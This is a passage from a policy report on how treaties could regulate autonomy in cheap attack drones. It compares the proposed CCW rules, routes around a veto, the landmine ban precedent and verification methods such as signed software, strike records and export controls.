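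| Proposed rule | Lock-on FPV drone | Area-search drone | Anti-drone turret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the description cover it? | No, but disputed if it also has a search mode | Yes | Only if it can fire without a person |
| Unpredictable effects | Not covered | Disputed; depends on the traffic | Probably legal |
| Targeting people | Not covered | Banned if it looks for people | Legal if it fires only at drones |
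| Military by nature | Not covered | Tanks legal; "any truck" banned | Attack drones legal; commercial quadcopters disputed |
| Limits on area and time | Not covered | Needs a boundary and a timer | Needs fixed directions of fire |
| Who applies the rules | Pilot, at lock-on | Whoever sets the target type, area and time | Turret commander and operator |

None of these rules cover the lock-on drone, because its pilot chooses the target. He could even lock on to a soldier on foot, since the ban on targeting people applies only to autonomous weapons. The ordinary law of war would still apply. The proposed rules would probably not cover the drone even if its lock jumped to another vehicle.

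The Red Cross proposal would ban an area-search drone set to look for soldiers, wherever the crew sent it. A drone set to look for tanks could be legal, even though tanks have people inside, because the software would be matching the shape of a tank. The proposal would forbid "any truck" as a target type, because armies use many civilian trucks and vans near the front, and these are military only because of how soldiers use them.

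Without the Red Cross's limit, the legality of a search for trucks would depend on whether its effects were predictable. Predictability depends on the traffic, as the earlier example of two roads showed, so using the same drone might be legal on one road and illegal on the next. A reviewer in the capital could not settle that in advance, so an officer who knew the traffic would have to decide.

A time limit would help that officer. Suppose a crew checks a stretch of road, sees no civilian vehicles and sends a drone to search it. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 10% in the first minute, 26% within three minutes and 95% within half an hour. The limit should run from when someone last looked at the road. If it started when the drone arrived, a ten-minute flight would already have made that information old.

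The December draft's supervision requirement would be easier to meet than the one in the US Senate's bill. The draft requires that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or disable itself. A crew can't deactivate a jammed drone, but a timer that stopped the drone from attacking would meet the requirement.

The turret fits the description if its software can fire the gun, even when the crew normally approves each shot. If the gun is wired so that it cannot fire until an operator presses a button, the turret falls outside the description because it cannot engage a target alone. A covered turret would remain legal while it fired only at drones, but loading software that recognised soldiers would make it illegal.

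Read strictly, the Red Cross's limit would also stop turrets from firing automatically at some of the most common drones at the front. A jet-powered attack drone is military by nature, but a commercial quadcopter is a civilian product that becomes military when soldiers use it. Drafters could avoid this unintended result by allowing automatic fire at any uncrewed aircraft in airspace that the military has closed to others.

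The December draft requires a "responsible chain of command" but does not specify a rank. Each army would have to decide whether a sergeant may launch an area search or must ask the battalion. It would also have to tell its technicians which changes to report, since the September report no longer contains the passage on modified weapons.

### Would a treaty bind only the scrupulous?

Singapore, which shares the aim of binding rules, warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. Russia would probably stay out. A Ukrainian brigade might then have to recall its area-search drones while the Russian brigade opposite kept launching its own. The attacks in Kherson also show that Russian crews and their commanders ignore rules that already bind them.

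Supporters reply that a treaty would influence armies in other ways. Their most convincing argument is that it would affect how drones are designed. If the states that buy most of the world's drones outside Russia and China required a timer and a boundary, manufacturers would have a reason to build both into every drone, because maintaining software for one version is cheaper than for two. A manufacturer that sold only to states outside the treaty would not have this incentive.

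A rule against letting drones search for people would also help with training. An instructor can teach it in one sentence, and an officer can tell whether a crew has obeyed it by checking the drone's settings. The December draft's general standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is much harder to teach or check.

The effect on exports would be smaller. Under the draft, states are not to transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. This could stop sales of finished drones but would do little about cameras and small computers that cost about $100 and have thousands of civilian uses. Even finished weapons might get through, since Turkey sent the Kargu-2 to Libya despite a binding UN embargo.

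A treaty would help prosecutors mainly in the states that joined it. If those states made the ban part of their criminal law, a technician who altered a drone to hunt people could be guilty even if he never meant to harm a civilian. That would close part of the gap that altered software creates under the law of war crimes. But if Russia stayed out, Ukraine could not convict a captured Russian soldier merely for using a weapon the treaty prohibited, and would still have to prove an ordinary war crime.

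The treaty would therefore constrain the armies that joined it more than it would constrain Russia. Whether that is worth the military disadvantage depends on how useful the banned weapons become. The disadvantage is small now, because there is no good evidence that Ukrainian units routinely use area search against people. If area-search drones became reliable and Russia used them in large numbers, Ukraine would be under strong pressure to leave the treaty or break it.

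### Ways around the veto

Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to work outside the CCW. They still have one option inside it. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and every state can attend. In September, Panama suggested exploring this route. The 66 parties that say they are ready to negotiate would be just enough, but some may not want to do so over Russia's objections. Article 8 also leaves it unclear whether the conference could adopt a protocol by vote.

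The General Assembly could open negotiations and adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, so no state would have a veto. A treaty made there could also cover police and border forces, while the CCW deals with armed conflict. But many of the 163 states that voted for October's resolution might not join a treaty. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, and South Korea and India also opposed parallel talks. A group of willing states could instead hold its own conference and write stricter rules, but the main military powers would be even less likely to join.

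| Route | Can one state block it? | Is the result binding? | Would the main military powers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW experts' group | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| Article 8 conference | Unclear | Yes, for states that join | Possibly |
| General Assembly treaty | No | Yes, for states that join | In the talks, perhaps; few would join |
| Conference of willing states | No, unless they choose consensus | Yes, for states that join | Unlikely |
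| Political declaration | No | No | Some |

Political declarations are quicker to agree than treaties. The United States launched one on military AI and autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for legal reviews, training and the ability to deactivate weapons that behave in unintended ways, but it is not legally binding.

A narrower declaration could be more useful for cheap drones. States that buy them or pay for Ukraine's could agree to fund only guidance modules that record the pilot's lock-on, run approved software and keep area search in a separate version. Purchase contracts would bind manufacturers to these conditions. They would not cover a module that a brigade bought with its own money or software that its workshop wrote.

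## The landmine ban: can rules on cheap weapons be enforced?

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a rule on autonomy in cheap drones. An antipersonnel mine costs a few dollars, and a squad can lay it. It explodes when someone steps on it, so no soldier chooses the victim. Most governments gave up the weapon, even though the treaty has no permanent inspectors. But since December 2025 five of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty, and Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations until the war ends.

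### How the ban works

Supporters of a mine ban were held back by the CCW's consensus requirement, as supporters of rules on autonomous weapons are now. In the mid-1990s, governments there agreed only on modest limits on mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

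Members promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they report their progress every year. They are also supposed to punish violations under their own laws, but more than 50 have not passed suitable legislation, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). ICBL-CMC grew out of the coalition of campaign groups that pushed for the treaty. Its researchers collect evidence of mine use, production and stocks in every country and publish it each year, so they do much of the work inspectors do under other treaties.

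A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General. Thailand did this in July 2025, after mines injured several of its soldiers near the Cambodian border. It said the mines were of a type that its army neither used nor stocked. A mine expert who studied photographs of mines from the area judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and that there had been no independent investigation. The mines were good evidence of their type and age, but the governments still disagreed about who had laid them.

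### What it achieved

By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines. Only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks to destroy, and both were more than 15 years past their deadlines. Global Rift reports that 32 members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

*2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that mines and other unexploded weapons still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. About 84% of the victims were civilians.

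Half of the casualties were in two countries that haven't joined the treaty, so these figures don't show that members are cheating. Myanmar had 1,891 and Syria 1,602, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Syria, many of the victims were people returning home after the war.

The treaty has had less effect on armed groups, which used mines in ten member states in 2024 and 2025. Homemade mines caused about a third of all recorded casualties in 2024. Destroying an army's stockpile does not stop someone from building a mine out of explosives and a simple switch. A ministry has the same difficulty controlling software made in a brigade workshop.

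The treaty is probably not the only reason armies destroyed 55 million mines, because some had already decided they could manage without them. But it gave those armies a deadline for destroying their stocks, and it made it hard to buy mines again without being noticed.

### Leaving under threat

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Of the six NATO countries that share a land border with Russia, only Norway has stayed.

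Shortly before their governments moved to leave the landmine ban, several armies had said they didn't need mines. The commander of Latvia's forces said in January 2024 that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems". He added that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no current need to leave the ban. Three months later, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal, saying they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice".

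Finland reversed its position almost as fast. In October 2024, it joined the other Nordic countries in a statement reaffirming their commitment to the treaty. On 1 April 2025, its prime minister announced that Finland was preparing to leave, while saying that it faced no immediate military threat.

The ministers seem to have cared more about keeping an option open, and perhaps sending Russia a signal, than about obtaining a weapon their armies had asked for. A rule that depends on armies not wanting a weapon can therefore fail quickly once politicians are afraid. However, the generals may have changed their minds as they learned more from the war in Ukraine, and Finland has not published the review behind its decision.

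All five countries left openly and had to give six months' notice, so other governments had months of warning. The five had also already destroyed their stockpiles, so they needed to make or buy new mines before they could lay many. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will produce them. A state that left a treaty on drone software, by contrast, could send its brigades a search mode on the day its withdrawal took effect.

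Ukraine couldn't leave the treaty, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the country is at war. In July 2025, it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can sometimes release a state from a treaty. ICBL-CMC responds that the ban applies "under any circumstances" and that its drafters wrote it with war in mind. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other members rejected the suspension at a meeting in December 2025. Ukraine did not attend, according to ICBL-CMC's *Statement on Compliance* (2025), and a year later it still regarded the treaty as suspended.

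Some Ukrainian units seem to have used mines before the government announced its position. The evidence includes soldiers' social media posts, and UN News (2025) mentions devices that drones had apparently dropped. Posts also suggest that companies and individuals in Ukraine make antipersonnel mines. The scale is unclear, and the United States had also sent Ukraine mines in late 2024. But a treaty on autonomous drones would face a similar problem, with workshops making and crews using a weapon their government had promised to give up, and the government then defending its right to use it.

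Better inspections would not have kept Finland in the mine ban treaty or made Ukraine obey it, because the treaty's worst crisis had little to do with secret cheating.

### Mines and software

| | Antipersonnel mine | Autonomy in a cheap drone |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | None | The same cameras and small computers have thousands |
| Counting it | Inspectors can count mines in a depot | Inspectors can count drones, but can't see which modes they have |
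| Return after an inspection | The army has to make or buy new mines | A technician can install software in minutes |
| Evidence after use | Unexploded mines stay in the ground | The drone usually destroys itself |
| Danger to civilians | Can last for decades | Mostly ends with the flight |
| Military value | Modest, in the Latvian army's view | High for lock-on, uncertain for area search |

The danger to civilians won the campaign against landmines much of its support. Mines injured children and farmers long after wars had ended, and photographs of the victims made the weapon shameful. But a farmer killed by an autonomous drone during a battle looks much like one killed by artillery or an ordinary FPV drone.

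Inspectors also have nothing obvious to measure that would show whether a drone can search for its own targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by the neutrons it gave off. A drone's body gives off no comparable signal, so inspectors would have to examine its software.

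Suppose inspectors visit a brigade that has 1,000 drones, 50 of them with a forbidden search mode. If they spend two or three days examining the software on 60 drones picked at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. But a technician could remove the search mode before the visit and put it back the morning after, whereas a brigade hiding 50 mines would still have to store them somewhere.

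The mine ban already covers a weapon with two modes, the Claymore, a small directional charge that a soldier can fire by remote control or connect to a tripwire. The treaty allows remote firing, because a person decides when to fire, but prohibits tripwires, because the victim sets off the charge. Some members have altered their Claymores to accept only electrical firing and have destroyed the tripwires, while others rely on orders. States could likewise remove area search from drones that also have lock-on, or order soldiers not to use it. However, a soldier can improvise a tripwire from string, while building a good search mode takes skilled programmers.

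### What governments could check instead

No single check covers the decision to acquire autonomy, the decision to alter it and the decision to switch it on.

| What to check | Decision it reaches | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' software releases | Acquire | The government that buys or pays for the drones |
| Locked settings and signed updates | Alter, and sometimes switch on | The same government |
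| Strike records | Switch on | The crew's own army |
| Training and doctrine | Switch on | The crew's own army, and allies who train with it |
| Captured drones | Acquire or alter | The enemy |
| Exports of chips and cameras | Acquire | Exporting countries |

A ministry could require drone makers to submit every version of their software before delivering it. Reviewers would test whether the software could choose a target and then record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An officer could later compare this fingerprint with that of the software on a drone in a brigade's store. This would work well for a few large makers but would miss software that a workshop wrote itself. A foreign inspector would probably never see the files, because Ukrainian companies encrypt them.

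A government could require drone modules to run only signed software. The maker could also lock area search behind a code held by a battalion commander, so that a crew would need the commander's approval to switch it on. A determined technician could get around both by replacing the whole module. The larger weakness is that a government office holds the signing key. These locks would make it harder for a brigade to enable area search on its own, but if ministers decided they needed it, the office could approve it for every drone the same day.

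**Strike records.** Crews' equipment could save the lock-on picture and the drone's settings, as the US Senate's bill would require. An army could then compare these files with the number of drones it delivered. If a battalion received 1,000 drones, still had 100 and handed in records of 700 flights, its commander would have to explain the other 200. Crews could invent crashes or deliberately lose files, and honest crews under fire will lose some too. The enemy would never see the records, so it couldn't use them to check that crews were keeping to the rules.

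**Training and doctrine.** *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists training and written procedures among the practical steps that the American directive requires. Outsiders can check some of this without seeing code. For example, an ally that trains Ukrainian crews would know whether instructors taught them to launch area searches. But crews may still break the rules they were taught, as Russian soldiers presumably did when they attacked civilians in Kherson. The risk is greater if commanders reward crews only for hits.

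Examining captured drones is the only check that works on an unwilling government. Ukrainian investigators could read the target-recognition code of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia because nobody had encrypted it. Encryption would probably have stopped them. Readable code shows what a drone could do, but not always what it did on its last flight or who installed the software. The investigators also work for one side in the war, so other countries may doubt their findings, as Cambodia doubted Thailand's. It would help if experts from a neutral country copied the drone's memory before anyone else handled it.

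### Ninety-three foreign parts

Export controls are attractive because hardware is easier to track than software. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that governments trying to detect the misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware, since software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. The United States has restricted sales of chips to Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

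More than four years of these controls did not stop Russia from obtaining foreign electronics for its Geran-5 attack drone. In the autumn of 2026, a new version of the drone came down almost intact in a Ukrainian field. Ukraine's military intelligence service took it apart and found 93 foreign-made electronic components, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. The drone is in effect a small cruise missile that can carry a 90-kilogram warhead about 1,000 kilometres.

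Some of those parts may never have been restricted, and the count doesn't show how many more Gerans Russia would have built if it could have bought everything freely. Controls may have made the parts more expensive or slower to arrive. The drone also contained a Russian-made copy of a foreign satellite-navigation antenna, as one would expect if imports were difficult. But because Russia can now make the copy, controls on that antenna would achieve little.

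FPV drones would be even harder to control. The Geran-5 is a large weapon built in factories, while an FPV drone's guidance module needs only a camera and a small computer. If each computer weighs 50 grams, enough for 100,000 drones would weigh five tonnes and fit in one truck. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about checking agreements on AI, but mainly for AI whose development depends on thousands of highly specialised chips. Developers keep large numbers of those expensive chips together, whereas shops all over the world sell cheap chips similar to the ones in an FPV drone.

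Controls on parts also can't restrict lock-on and area search separately, because both can use the same camera and computer. Restrictions tight enough to stop Russia from getting small cameras would probably hurt Ukrainian drone makers too, since they depend on the same kind of cheap imported electronics.

Taking captured weapons apart is still worthwhile. Ukraine's intelligence service published its list of components, and investigators can sometimes trace a chip's seller from its markings, which can expose a smuggler or careless distributor. This works better for punishing suppliers than for enforcing a rule about what a drone's software may do.

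### Rules that held without inspectors

Some people conclude that a rule nobody can verify is worthless or even harmful, because an army that obeys it gives up an advantage that a secret cheater keeps. If both sides expect cheating, neither has much reason to obey.

This reasoning is sound when secret cheating would bring a large advantage. For example, if a treaty required drones to break off an attack whenever they lost the link to their operators, a brigade that obeyed could rarely be sure that the opposing brigade was obeying too. But the reasoning doesn't apply to every unverifiable rule, because several such rules have held for decades.

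Blinding lasers are the most relevant case. In 1995, the CCW's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. American and Chinese developers had already built lasers that could do this. The ban included no inspections, and it still let armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, although some of those lasers can also damage eyes. Whether a laser is legal therefore depends on what its designers intended, which is about as hard to verify as the purpose of a piece of software. No large-scale use of blinding lasers has been confirmed since, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts the ban among the successes of arms control.

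Armies have probably obeyed the ban on blinding lasers mainly because they didn't need the weapons. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Many people also found deliberate blinding repugnant. Inspectors couldn't have identified a forbidden laser easily, but army doctors would have noticed dozens of soldiers arriving with burned retinas. Doctors couldn't detect autonomous drone attacks this way, because a drone that finds its target on its own causes the same wounds as one flown by a pilot.

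Poison gas shows how reciprocity can work. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks but did not use gas against each other's troops, partly because each expected retaliation. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against armies that could not retaliate with gas. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that states generally depend on reciprocity to enforce arms control, because no higher authority punishes violations. But reciprocity requires each side to notice when the other breaks the rule. Soldiers know when they are under a gas attack, but a crew that loses a truck to a drone may never learn whether a pilot chose the target.

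Widespread cheating would be easier to notice than a single violation. Suppose 1,000 soldiers use a forbidden area-search mode, and each has a one in 500 chance per year of posting a video, telling a journalist or talking after capture. The chance that at least one reveals it within a year is about 86%. With only 20 soldiers, it is about 4%. These numbers are invented, but Ukrainian soldiers did post evidence of their own mine use, and Russian Telegram channels publicized the attacks in Kherson. An army that made area search standard probably couldn't keep it secret, though a small test unit probably could for a long time.

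By these standards, a ban on letting drones search for people has the best prospects of the rules under discussion. Many people already find such weapons repugnant, and an army would lose little by giving them up while cheap drones still struggle to recognise soldiers on foot. Drones could get better at this before the Geneva experts report back in 2028. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army relied on them. If they wait until their brigades depend on drones that hunt soldiers, a ban will mean giving up a weapon in the middle of a war, as the mine ban required of Ukraine.
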